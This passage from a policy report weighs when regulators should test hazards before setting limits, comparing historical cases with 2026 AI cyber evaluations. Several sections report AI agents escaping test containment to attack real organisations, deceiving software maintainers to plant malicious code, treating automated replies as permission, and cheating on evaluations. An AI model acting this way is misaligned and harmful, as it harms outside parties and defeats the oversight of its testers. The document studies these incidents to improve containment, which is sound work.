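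Evidence from outside the tests also suggests that the capability is real. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's investigation of an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic found that AI had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

### What ten runs can show

Three successes in ten is a rate of 30 per cent, but a model with quite a different true rate could easily produce the same result. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the true rate were 7 per cent, three or more successes in ten would happen about one time in 40. If it were 65 per cent, three or fewer would be equally rare.

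| Range | Model | Successes | 95% interval for the true rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7–65 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7–65 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100 |

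The rise from three successes to six is only weak evidence that the newer version is better. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would split nine successes at least this unevenly about 37 per cent of the time. The newer version probably is better, since it also finished a range that the older one had failed to finish. By the formula used for the biology trial, about 40 runs of each version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30 and 60 per cent. Estimating one model's success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 runs.

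OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored two out of ten on The Last Ones in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and three out of ten in AISI's May report. Rankings based on such scores depend partly on luck. Counting the steps completed gives more information about each run than a success rate, which treats an attack that stops at step 31 the same as one that stops at step 2.

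The precision a tester needs depends on the question. An attacker who can try repeatedly, with a 30 per cent success rate, has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Even at 7 per cent, the chance is about even. Real attackers may not get ten attempts, because a failed one can alert the defenders. Still, three successes in ten were enough to show that the model could do the task, which is all that some thresholds require.

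### A harder network, solved every time

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range it expected no model released in 2026 to solve, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike AISI's older ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route for the attacker, and its security is stronger. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review its design.

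On 1 December 2026 AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the range in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. An unrelated fault cut short its twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A dozen runs are more than enough to distinguish a model that always succeeds from one that never does, although they leave an intermediate success rate very uncertain.

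The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At the lower price, 100 runs would cost about $17,000, less than the cost of a single field in Britain's GM crop trials. Building the range takes far more effort than running it, and models can quickly become too capable for it. Once two models score 100 per cent, the range can no longer show which is better or how much more either could do.

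AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards switched off, on a small network that had automated protection but no security team to respond and none of the cloud services that most organisations use. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

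### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In July 2026 AISI accidentally measured one kind of propensity while comparing an old range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test systems. They found that in ten runs (8 per cent), AI agents (models that work through many steps on their own) had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 such actions.

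In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and deceived people to get it accepted. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no real harm, but admitted that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent, with an interval of 10 to 36). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run out of 35 (3 per cent, with an interval of 0.1 to 15). These intervals are too narrow because the usual formula assumes that runs are independent, and some of these were not. One agent left messages and materials online that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort.

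The conditions of the test limit the conclusions further:

- AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.
- Nobody had told the agents not to target people or organisations outside the test.
- Some prompts contained a mistake that led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules.
- AISI could not be sure when the agents understood that their targets were real.

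The faulty prompts do not fully explain this behavior, because some agents behaved the same way even when they had the instructions they needed. But the figures apply to very hard cyber tasks with the classifiers off, so they are not a valid estimate of how often an ordinary office assistant would misbehave.

The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". This is harsh but fair, since AISI had chosen to give the agents the connection. A week before the discovery, AISI had reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so it had reason to expect that an agent with a hard task would look for a way round the rules.

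### The same behaviour in a simulation

In September AISI tested for similar behaviour in a sealed simulation, where an agent could attack only imitations of outside targets. GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The first two percentages would fit 14 and 3 out of 48 runs. If those were the counts, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be about 17 to 44 per cent for Astra and 1 to 17 per cent for Sol, so the difference between the two models would be unlikely to be due to chance.

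The classifiers were again off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* explains that AISI also gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have pushed it towards unusual methods. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The older models never asked. Some of the 29.2 per cent may therefore reflect the ambiguous reply, though that can't be the whole explanation, because when AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the task to listed parts of the simulation, the model still occasionally completed an attack outside them.

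AISI considered simulation awareness the main limitation. A model that detects it is in a simulation might attack more freely because nobody can be hurt, or behave better because somebody may be watching.

OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. The company reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, based partly on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but both findings could be correct. A model might overstep less often in routine work and more often after failing several times at a hard security task. How often a model oversteps depends on the situation as well as the model, so a single rate means little without a description of the test.

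### Tests that reached real organisations

The worst incident of the year happened in July, when agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to a Hugging Face statement reproduced in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them. OpenAI did not notice for a week, according to unnamed sources cited in iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026).

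Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cyber evaluations, and later reported a fourth incident. The same outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left Claude connected. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts for similar cases and found none as serious. A weakness of this search is that Claude was checking the conduct of other Claude models.

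OpenAI acknowledged that a similar error at Irregular, a company that tests its models, had exposed a supposedly isolated test to the internet. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI published this on the same day as AISI's incident report. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had entered the country's Medicare statistics portal and read non-public files. Help Net Security counts this among the incidents that occurred during testing.

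Testing slowed as a result. AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations. The Press Trust of India reported that in late September OpenAI paused training and evaluation that gave its most capable models access to tools, after an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions. Besides harming outsiders, an escaped test delays the evidence that regulators and developers are waiting for.

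### Containment at each stage

Before Sandia lit its methane pond, it calculated how far an unlit gas cloud could drift and kept everyone beyond that distance. Similarly, testers of AI agents should have evidence, before a run begins, that an agent that tries hard to escape will fail.

They also need fresh evidence for each stage. Containment that held one model may not hold a more capable one, just as a barrier that held a small spill may not hold a larger one. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and admitted that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough. The decision to go on should therefore depend on proof that containment works for the next stage, whether that stage brings a new model, longer runs or wider access.

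The incidents suggest that such proof would have to cover three kinds of failure. To catch setup errors like those at Irregular and at Anthropic's partner, testers need to check from inside the test system that nothing outside it can be reached. To guard against a breakout like the one at OpenAI, somebody needs to attack the barrier with a model at least as capable as the one under test. AISI's engineers did something similar in early July, when they used leading models to look for setup errors in their research platform. But this could not have prevented the incident three weeks later, because the internet access was deliberate. To guard against that kind of failure, testers need a rule that somebody must justify every connection, and a monitor that can stop a run in progress. AISI's agents were active from 25 to 28 July before anybody noticed, although AISI contained the incident within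 about an hour of discovering it.

AISI has promised both of these, along with checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. AISI ran all the Zero Energy tests with the internet off, but the Zero Energy range still contained the setup error that let the models start too far inside. The error harmed nobody because it was within the simulation, but it was the same kind of mistake that had let other agents out. The NCSC's review of the design had evidently not caught it, which is a good reason to test the barriers in practice as well as review their design.

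Strict containment makes a test less realistic. A model without internet access cannot download the tools that a human attacker would use, and it may detect that its environment is simulated. Realistic imitations of outside targets, like those AISI used in September, are probably the best compromise so far. Testers can base them on past incidents, but AISI acknowledged that tests built this way do not reveal failures that no earlier model has shown.

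### High in February, Critical in September

OpenAI had to classify its models while this evidence was still coming in. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has two cyber thresholds:

- *High*: the model removes existing obstacles to carrying out cyber operations on a large scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets.
- *Critical*: the model can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

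In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as if each new model would reach the High level. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports that OpenAI cited a capture-the-flag benchmark as evidence of rapid progress. GPT-5 had scored 27 per cent on it, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent a few months later. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, much as it had treated ChatGPT Agent for biology. In August it wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and in September it classified the model as Critical. It released Astra with safeguards, including stricter refusals for users it flags as potentially high risk.

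Jackson and colleagues had criticised thresholds like these in January. They found that many rely solely on benchmark scores or narrow scenarios and are only weakly connected to evidence about real attacks. They want numerical thresholds that combine several kinds of evidence in a Bayesian network, a model that links the probabilities of separate events. If a model succeeds in 60 per cent of attacks on an undefended network, and a security team would stop nine out of ten of those, its chance of success against a defended network is 6 per cent. If the team would stop only half, the chance is 30 per cent. The quality of the defence matters as much as the benchmark score, yet none of AISI's ranges so far has included a security team. This is also a practical problem for the proposal, because the network's results depend on the quality of the estimates people put into it.

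The criticism applies only partly to the decision on GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI combined public and private benchmarks with expert assessments. Outside tests also found a large increase in capability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported an average success rate of 59 per cent on one set of long attack scenarios, against 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the definition of Critical doesn't specify a success rate or how many systems count as "many", so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether a model that succeeds three times in ten would meet it.

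Zero Energy comes close to testing the second condition for Critical, because the models were given only a general goal and faced a hardened network with no planted attack route. The result, which AISI published three months after OpenAI's decision, supports the stricter classification but cannot confirm it, because the test had no defenders. In the reactor cooling case, by contrast, the large test run after the rule was made showed that the AEC had been more cautious than necessary.

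Both thresholds concern capability, but the incidents of 2026 were largely failures of propensity (what a model tends to do) and containment. OpenAI said that it had rated its earlier models High and that Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were therefore apparently running on models rated below OpenAI's top cyber threshold.

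## What the cases share, and when testing first is worth it

The table compares the seven cases. Durations run from the start of planning or research to the main result, unless the entry gives a different measure.

| Case | Source of dispute | Order of test and limit | Cost | Duration | Result | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas tankers | Models of fires far larger than any experiment | Planning distance in 2004, fire tests in 2009 | Total not available | Six years (2006–2012) | Standard hazard distance 3% shorter | Almost none |
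| Heavy gas clouds | How fast air mixes into a cloud | Provisional models, then trials | Over £1.7 million for the large trials | Eight years (1976–1984) | Findings from small clouds held for large ones | Better calculations for each site, no single limit |
| Reactor cooling | Whether emergency water would cool the core | Limits in 1971 and 1973, large test in 1978 | About $100 million for the last phase alone | 11 years from redesign to first large nuclear test | Fuel stayed hundreds of degrees below the limit | Same limits, but realistic calculations allowed from 1988 |
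| Aircraft fuel | Whether an additive would prevent a crash fire | Test before a planned rule | Not available | 20 years (1964–1984) | The aircraft burned | The FAA dropped the rule |
| GM crops | Harm to farmland wildlife, and what counts as harm | Voluntary moratorium, trials, then a decision | About £6 million | Five years to the first results (1998–2003) | Fewer weeds with two crops, more with a third | Ministers rejected two crops and accepted one |
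| AI and biological weapons | How much AI helps novices | Safeguards from May 2025, results in February 2026 | $1.9 million | Over a year, including eight weeks in the laboratory | No significant difference on the main measure | None visible |
| AI cyber attack | What models can do to protected networks, and what they do unasked | Company rating in September 2026, hardest test published in December | $168–429 for a median run | Five months to build, 15–43 hours for a median run | Two models succeeded every time | Supported the rating without changing it |

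Only the aircraft crash and the crop trials determined a rule. In both cases the regulator faced a yes-or-no decision and had not yet committed to an answer. In the other five cases, a limit, a rating or a working figure already existed, and the results confirmed it, improved the calculations behind it or made no visible difference.

An innocent explanation for this is that a regulator who starts with a good estimate has little to correct, and Sandia's estimate of 1,600 m turned out to be good. This explanation fits the biology trial less well, because the trial ruled out the uplift that the median forecaster had predicted, yet the safeguards stayed.

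The cases give no reason to expect either good or bad news from a large test. The reactor test was milder than the small experiments had suggested, the aircraft crash was worse, and the crop trials had mixed results.

Time was usually a bigger obstacle than money. The five older programmes took between five and 20 years. A cyber test takes hours, but developers replace the tested models within months.

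Every test also differed from real conditions. Sandia burned its methane on a sheltered pond, and AISI's networks had no security team. Lezaun and Millo (2005), in *Regulatory Experiments*, call this difference the "experimental gap". The gap makes a trial useful, because the regulator can control things that nobody controls outside, but it also gives anyone who dislikes the result a reason to reject it. Opponents of GM crops attacked the British trials before the results came out, and the industry's supporters attacked them afterwards, arguing that the trials had measured the effects of herbicides rather than of the crops themselves.

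A campaigner for Friends of the Earth said that the trials could never be enough to approve the crops but might be enough to reject them. This is logical for somebody who thinks a product might do several kinds of harm, although it sounds like bad faith. A test for one harm can give regulators a reason to reject the product, but it can't rule out the other harms.

Lezaun and Millo thought the crop trials had broken a stalemate by narrowing the argument to things people could measure, and by letting ministers judge each crop separately. They did not expect trials to produce consensus.

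### What a test is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after a test instead of before it, not counting the test's cost. Suppose a regulator must choose between a strict limit and a loose one. The strict limit costs society £20 million whether or not the hazard is severe. The loose limit costs £100 million if the hazard is severe, which has a probability of 0.3, and nothing otherwise.

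Without a test, the loose limit has an expected cost of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the regulator chooses the strict one, which costs 20. With a perfect test, the regulator would choose the strict limit only if the hazard were severe, which gives an expected cost of 0.3 × 20 = 6. The perfect test is therefore worth 20 − 6 = 14.

Now suppose the test is right only 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the hazard is severe.

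- The test indicates a severe hazard with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. The regulator then chooses the strict limit and pays 20.
- The test indicates a mild hazard with probability 0.62. The chance that the hazard is severe after all is then 0.06 / 0.62, or just under 10 per cent. The loose limit has an expected cost of about 9.7, so the regulator chooses it.

The expected cost is 0.38 × 20 + 0.62 × 9.7, or about 13.6, so this test is worth 6.4. The regulator should pay for it if it costs 5 but not if it costs 10.

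If the chance of a severe hazard is 5 per cent, the regulator starts with the loose limit, at an expected loss of 5. An alarming result from the same test raises the chance to about 17 per cent and the expected loss from the loose limit to about 17, which is still less than 20. The test has no value because no result would change the regulator's choice.

| Chance that the hazard is severe | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test | Value of a test that is right 80% of the time |
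|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | loose | 4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | either | 16 | 9.6 |
| 0.3 | strict | 14 | 6.4 |
| 0.6 | strict | 8 | 0 |

With these costs, the 80 per cent test has value only if the initial chance is between about 6 and 50 per cent. Disagreement among experts is therefore not enough to justify a test. If one group puts the chance at 60 per cent and another at 90, both should choose the strict limit without waiting for a test of this quality.

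Regulators do not seem to use value of information analysis much. *Value of Information Analysis in Environmental Health Risk Management Decisions* (Yokota and Thompson, 2004) found that most applications in the field were still demonstrations, mainly because the calculations were complex. Almost 20 years later, *Background on Value of Information Analyses and Overview of Published Framework* (Paoli, 2023) said that toxicology still lacked practical applications.

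When experts dispute a hazard, the calculation depends on the probability they disagree about. A regulator can avoid part of this problem by working out the range of probabilities in which a test would matter and checking how many experts' estimates fall inside it.

### What delay does to the value

So far we have assumed that the test result arrives immediately. Suppose instead that the test takes time and that the costs are spread evenly over 20 years. The strict limit then costs 1 a year. The loose limit costs 5 a year if the hazard is severe, and its expected cost is 1.5 a year. After the test that is 80 per cent accurate, the expected cost falls to 0.68 a year. The value of the test now depends on how long it takes and on which limit applies in the meantime.

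| Length of test | Value with the strict limit in force meanwhile | Value with the loose limit in force meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 5 years | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| 10 years | 3.2 | −1.8 |

If the loose limit applies during the test, a regulator who expects the test to take more than about eight years would do better to impose the strict limit immediately instead of testing. If the regulator instead applies whichever limit looks better on present evidence during the test, a longer wait for results makes the test less valuable, but its value cannot fall below zero before subtracting the cost of running it.

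A slower test can be worth less even if it is more accurate. Paoli, a consultant who presented his work at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the example of a chemical that costs society $10 million a year for 20 years. A quick test takes one year, new rules take two more, and the annual cost then drops to $5 million. The total is $115 million instead of $200 million, so the test is worth $85 million. A better test would cut the annual cost to $4 million, but it takes eight years. After two more years for new rules, only ten years remain at the lower cost, so the test is worth $60 million.

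*A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) develops its method for two imaginary regulators. One balances the cost of illness against the cost of controls. The other must be fairly sure that a chemical's risk is above a fixed target before acting, or below it before clearing the chemical.

In another of Paoli's examples, the regulator with the fixed target was unable to decide 69 per cent of the time after a $5,000 test that took a year, and 36 per cent of the time after a $5 million test that took five years. The quick test was still worth more to both regulators. The slow test had a negative value for the one who balanced costs, because five years of delay did more harm than the extra precision could prevent.

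These examples use invented numbers, and the EPA has an interest in the conclusion because it developed a faster assessment that did well in its analysis, *EPA Value of Information Report* (Devito, Harrill and colleagues, 2024). *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* reports that cutting a test's duration or cost fivefold can matter more than cutting its uncertainty fivefold. But uncertainty becomes about as important when a regulator has to distinguish between small differences in risk.

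### Harm that nobody can undo

In the 20-year example, harm under the loose limit builds up evenly each year, but some hazards can do all their harm after a short exposure. Nobody can recall a gene that has spread to wild plants, or an AI model that people have downloaded. Suppose a severe hazard causes the full loss of 100 as soon as the loose limit applies. Testing under that limit then has an expected loss of 30 before the result arrives, which is more than the loss from keeping the strict limit for all 20 years.

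A larger possible harm also requires a more accurate test. If a severe hazard would cost 1,000 instead of 100, and its chance is still 0.3, a perfect test is still worth 14, but the 80 per cent test is now worth nothing. After a reassuring result, the chance that the hazard is severe is still almost 10 per cent, so the loose limit would have an expected cost of about 97. A reassuring result could justify the loose limit only if the test were right more than about 95 per cent of the time.

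Tightening a limit takes less evidence than loosening one. If the chance of a hazard this severe were 1 per cent, the regulator would start with the loose limit, which carries an expected loss of 10. An alarming result from the test that is right 80 per cent of the time would raise the expected loss to about 39, enough to justify the strict limit. A modest test can therefore justify tightening the limit on a catastrophic hazard even if it is too weak to justify loosening it. The biology trial was a modest test because it had too few participants.

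### When to test first

Five conditions favour testing before setting a limit:

- The dispute is mainly about facts and not about values.
- A feasible test could change the decision. The regulator should be able to say beforehand which results would lead to which limit.
- The test is safe. If it might harm outsiders, the testers can show beforehand that they can contain it.
- The hazard changes slowly compared with the test, so that the result still applies when it arrives.
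- The regulator can hold exposure down in the meantime.

A test is worth running only if its result could change the decision. The other conditions are matters of degree.

Britain's crop trials came closest to meeting all five. Seed companies had agreed to wait, farming methods change slowly, and the results could stop a crop or let it through. The trials still fell short on values, and their safety was disputed because critics feared that such large plantings would themselves permanently contaminate the countryside.

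Each of the other cases fell further short of at least one condition. American reactors were already running in 1971, so exposure continued. AI models change too quickly, and some of the cyber tests of 2026 were not safe. The aircraft fuel case was unusual because the contested product was a safety measure, so holding it back while the FAA tested it kept passengers exposed to the old danger.

### Interim limits and why they last

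An interim limit with a fixed review date works better than testing first when the activity is already under way, when the test will take years, or when the hazard changes so fast that a result soon goes out of date. It also suits a regulator that doubts its ability to keep up.

Lezaun and Millo describe such a case in finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) feared that trading stock options (contracts to buy or sell shares later at a set price) would encourage gambling and unsettle the markets. In 1972 it let a new Chicago exchange trade 16 types of contract as a pilot. The exchange needed approval for every change in its procedures, and the SEC could stop trading at any time. The exchange objected that this made the trial unrealistic, since a normal market would not have to ask permission. By 1976 trade was growing faster than the SEC could collect and analyse the data,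 so it stopped new types of contract from being added. The pilot was useful because it revealed this limit, although it provided little evidence about whether options were harmful.

Interim limits tend to stay in place, partly because changing a rule takes much the same work as making one. Wansley notes that firms can also deliberately flood an American agency with comments. The agency must then use scarce staff time to reply, risk losing in court, or give up.

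Companies that have paid to comply with a strict limit may also want to keep it, particularly if it deters new competitors. Officials have a similar incentive, because the public is likely to blame them for an accident after they loosen a limit but unlikely to notice the harm from needless caution. A loose limit, by contrast, lasts because an industry grows up around it. The limit can also weaken the case for the test meant to replace it, as the AEC found when it asked for research money.

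A long-standing limit may be right, but it can also go out of date, as the NRC's oxidation limit did when plant owners began using fuel for longer.

A review date helps only if somebody has to act on it. The regulator needs money for the test from the start, and a published statement of which results would lead it to tighten, keep or loosen the limit. Without these, renewing the limit is the easiest choice on the review date.

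### More testing as a way to delay

A company can gain by asking for a longer and more careful test, and the request will sound reasonable. In the 20-year example, if companies bear the cost of the strict limit, they save 1 for every year that the loose limit stays in force, whatever the test finds. Society as a whole loses an expected 0.5 a year.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal rules, suggested in a draft report to Congress that randomised trials might be useful for testing alternative rules in advance. For workplace safety, this could mean that some sites follow a new rule while others carry on as before. The Center for Effective Government's *Workplace Safety and Randomized Controlled Trials* (2012) called such trials a possible "weapon of delay".

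The center, an American advocacy group, replied that such trials would need many workplaces, cost millions of dollars and lose participants. Many occupational diseases take decades to appear, so a trial of a year or two would miss them. The center also argued that evidence strong enough to justify a large trial is strong enough to justify protecting everyone, and that the delay would harm the health of workers in the comparison group.

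Its main example was injury from repetitive movements. Hundreds of studies had found more tendonitis and similar injuries among workers who repeat the same task. According to the center, industry opponents of a federal rule first claimed that these injuries did not exist and, when that failed, asked for a randomised trial to show that a rule would prevent the injuries.

The objection about cost is weak, because a national rule that does not work can easily waste more than a trial costs. The objection about slow diseases is much harder to answer. The ethical argument is right when hundreds of studies agree, but it does not hold when experts do not know whether a measure helps, because nobody can then say in advance which group of workers is better off.

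*Toward a Culture of Persistent Regulatory Experimentation and Evaluation* (2009) also makes an ethical argument, but in favour of experiments, calling a credible comparison of costs and benefits for every rule "the only humane approach to regulation". That is a fair reply to anyone who assumes every safety rule works, but it doesn't help a worker whose injury takes longer to develop than the trial lasts.

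Opponents of a technology, as well as industry, can demand more testing. Reactor manufacturers were already getting licences and refused to pay for more experiments. In Britain, where a moratorium kept GM crops out of commercial fields, MPs who distrusted the GM maize wanted another trial before anyone planted it. Their objection to the first trial was sound, so a request for more testing can serve one side's interests and still be justified. It helps to ask people who want a test to state beforehand which result would change their minds. Those who ask for a different test after each unwelcome result are probably trying to delay a decision.

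### Lead in petrol

Regulators do not always need conclusive proof to act. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, upheld limits on leaded petrol although nobody had proved how much harm the lead from cars was doing.

Companies had added lead to petrol since 1923 to make engines more efficient, and scientists had questioned its safety from the beginning. The manufacturers disputed how much of the lead from petrol ended up in people. They hardly disputed that lead is toxic in high concentrations, that the body can absorb it from the air, or that petrol engines produced about 90 per cent of the lead in the air. An average adult absorbed 20 to 30 micrograms of lead a day from food alone, and some children also swallowed flakes of old paint. Lead in the blood has the same effect whatever its source.

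An experiment to separate these sources would have meant deliberately exposing people, including children, to lead. The EPA concluded that it was virtually impossible to identify exactly how much airborne lead endangers health, and looked instead at how much cars added to people's total exposure. Even so, the EPA took almost three years to get from its first notice to a final rule, and finished only after the same court, in a case brought by an environmental group, gave it 30 days to decide. The rule cut the average lead content of petrol to 0.5 grams per gallon, in steps over five years.

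The Clean Air Act let the EPA control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The manufacturers argued that this phrase required proof of actual harm, while the EPA interpreted it to mean a significant risk of harm. The court agreed with the EPA, observing that a hurricane can endanger a town and still miss it. The judges wrote that regulators under such a law should act before the harm occurs and ideally prevent it.

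This is a strong answer to the demand for proof when no ethical test could provide it, but it has limits. The decision depended on the wording of one law and was decided five to four, after a smaller panel of the court had set the rule aside. The judges asked whether the EPA had a rational basis for its conclusion, not whether the conclusion was correct. Robinson, who had written the reactor cooling opinion a year earlier, was in the majority. Both times the court deferred to an agency on a disputed hazard, allowing reactors to keep running in the first case and restricting an industry in the second.

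### Rules that expire

Some legal scholars answer the objection that testing causes delay by arguing that an agency can protect people and collect evidence at the same time. *Experimental Rules* (Gubler, 2014) proposes splitting an uncertain decision into stages. The agency first adopts a rule that is designed to produce data and expires automatically on a set date. The agency then has to decide on a long-term policy. Gubler expects courts to make it consider the data, because they can strike down arbitrary decisions. The end date guards against both endless testing and a bad rule becoming permanent.

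Agencies rarely adopt experimental rules. Gubler found that over ten years many agencies, including the SEC, used them less than 1 per cent of the time. He suggests this may be because interest groups see less value in a temporary rule, or because experimental rules take more resources to adopt. He wants courts to give agencies more freedom during the experimental stage.

In June 2020, by contrast, an American court struck down an SEC pilot that would have assigned stocks at random to groups with different trading fees and rebates. Three exchanges had sued, and *Appeals Court Tosses SEC’s Maker-Taker Pilot* (Flook, 2020) reports that the court found the SEC had no authority to impose a rule merely to collect data. *Court vacates SEC’s NMS transaction fee pilot* (Sherry, 2020) reports that one judge thought the SEC could run pilots without specific permission from Congress but had not properly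 explained what problem it was trying to solve. The SEC later imposed a lasting cap on the fees without running the pilot, and the court upheld it, Law360 reports.

Gubler's proposal also has less support in health and safety than in finance. *Regulatory Experimentation* (Bass 2017) made this criticism of a report that Gubler wrote for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure. Only one of the report's case studies, on greenhouse gases, examined health and safety, and Gubler had included it for a different reason. A badly chosen safety rule may injure people in the less protected group, which is a more serious harm than the money investors lose to a badly chosen trading fee.

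ACUS's *Learning from Regulatory Experience* (2017) recommended randomised trials "only where appropriate" and suggested other ways to learn. An agency can compare similar firms on either side of a state border where the rules differ, or let a firm try another method if it can show some evidence that the method will work. These comparisons are less reliable than randomised trials, because the firms may differ in other ways, but the agency doesn't have to withhold protection at random.

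If a protective rule lapses on Gubler's end date, a company that dislikes the rule gains by slowing the test down. If a strict interim limit instead continues until somebody produces evidence, the company has a reason to finish quickly, but opponents of its product gain from delay. The regulator should therefore choose what happens on the end date so that whoever controls the pace of the test loses by stalling. British ministers did something like this when they made any renewal of the GM maize approval depend on new evidence from the companies. However, a company may then decide the product is not worth the trouble, as Bayer did.

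## How AI capability tests could be run at scale before thresholds are fixed

Legislators and developers have already set thresholds for AI models, mostly without large-scale tests. The results of a test programme would therefore be used to revise existing rules, as with reactor cooling in the 1970s.

### Thresholds in law and company policy

The legal thresholds measure the computing power used to train a model, which developers can count in arithmetic operations. Models trained with more operations tend to be more capable. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The European Commission can also classify a model this way based on its capabilities or impact. Developers must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of passing the threshold,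 but may argue that their model is an exception, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its figure ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later modifications as well as the original training. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that describes how they define thresholds for capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It only requires developers to describe their approach and comply with their own framework, so Jackson and colleagues overstate it when they write that developers must specify measurable thresholds that trigger safeguards automatically.

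Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use, so it can tell whether the law will apply. But the amount of computation is weak evidence of what a model can do, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same computation. A threshold based on computation also goes out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the EU threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months.

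The AI Act requires the Commission to update the figure when necessary. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission was preparing in July 2025 to brief member states on a revision, but nine months later it had not committed to one. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies, so even this technical update involves a dispute about values. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators there removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covers. Instead, a state department will recommend changes to the legislature every year, starting by January 2027.

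METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025 and that nine of these policies included capability thresholds. The measurements they require vary widely.

| Threshold | What somebody has to measure |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Operations used in training, or capabilities and impact |
| California SB 53 | Operations used in training and later modification, plus the developer's revenue for the stricter duties |
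| OpenAI, biology, "High" | How much the model helps novices, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Magic, cyber | Whether the model cuts an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold |
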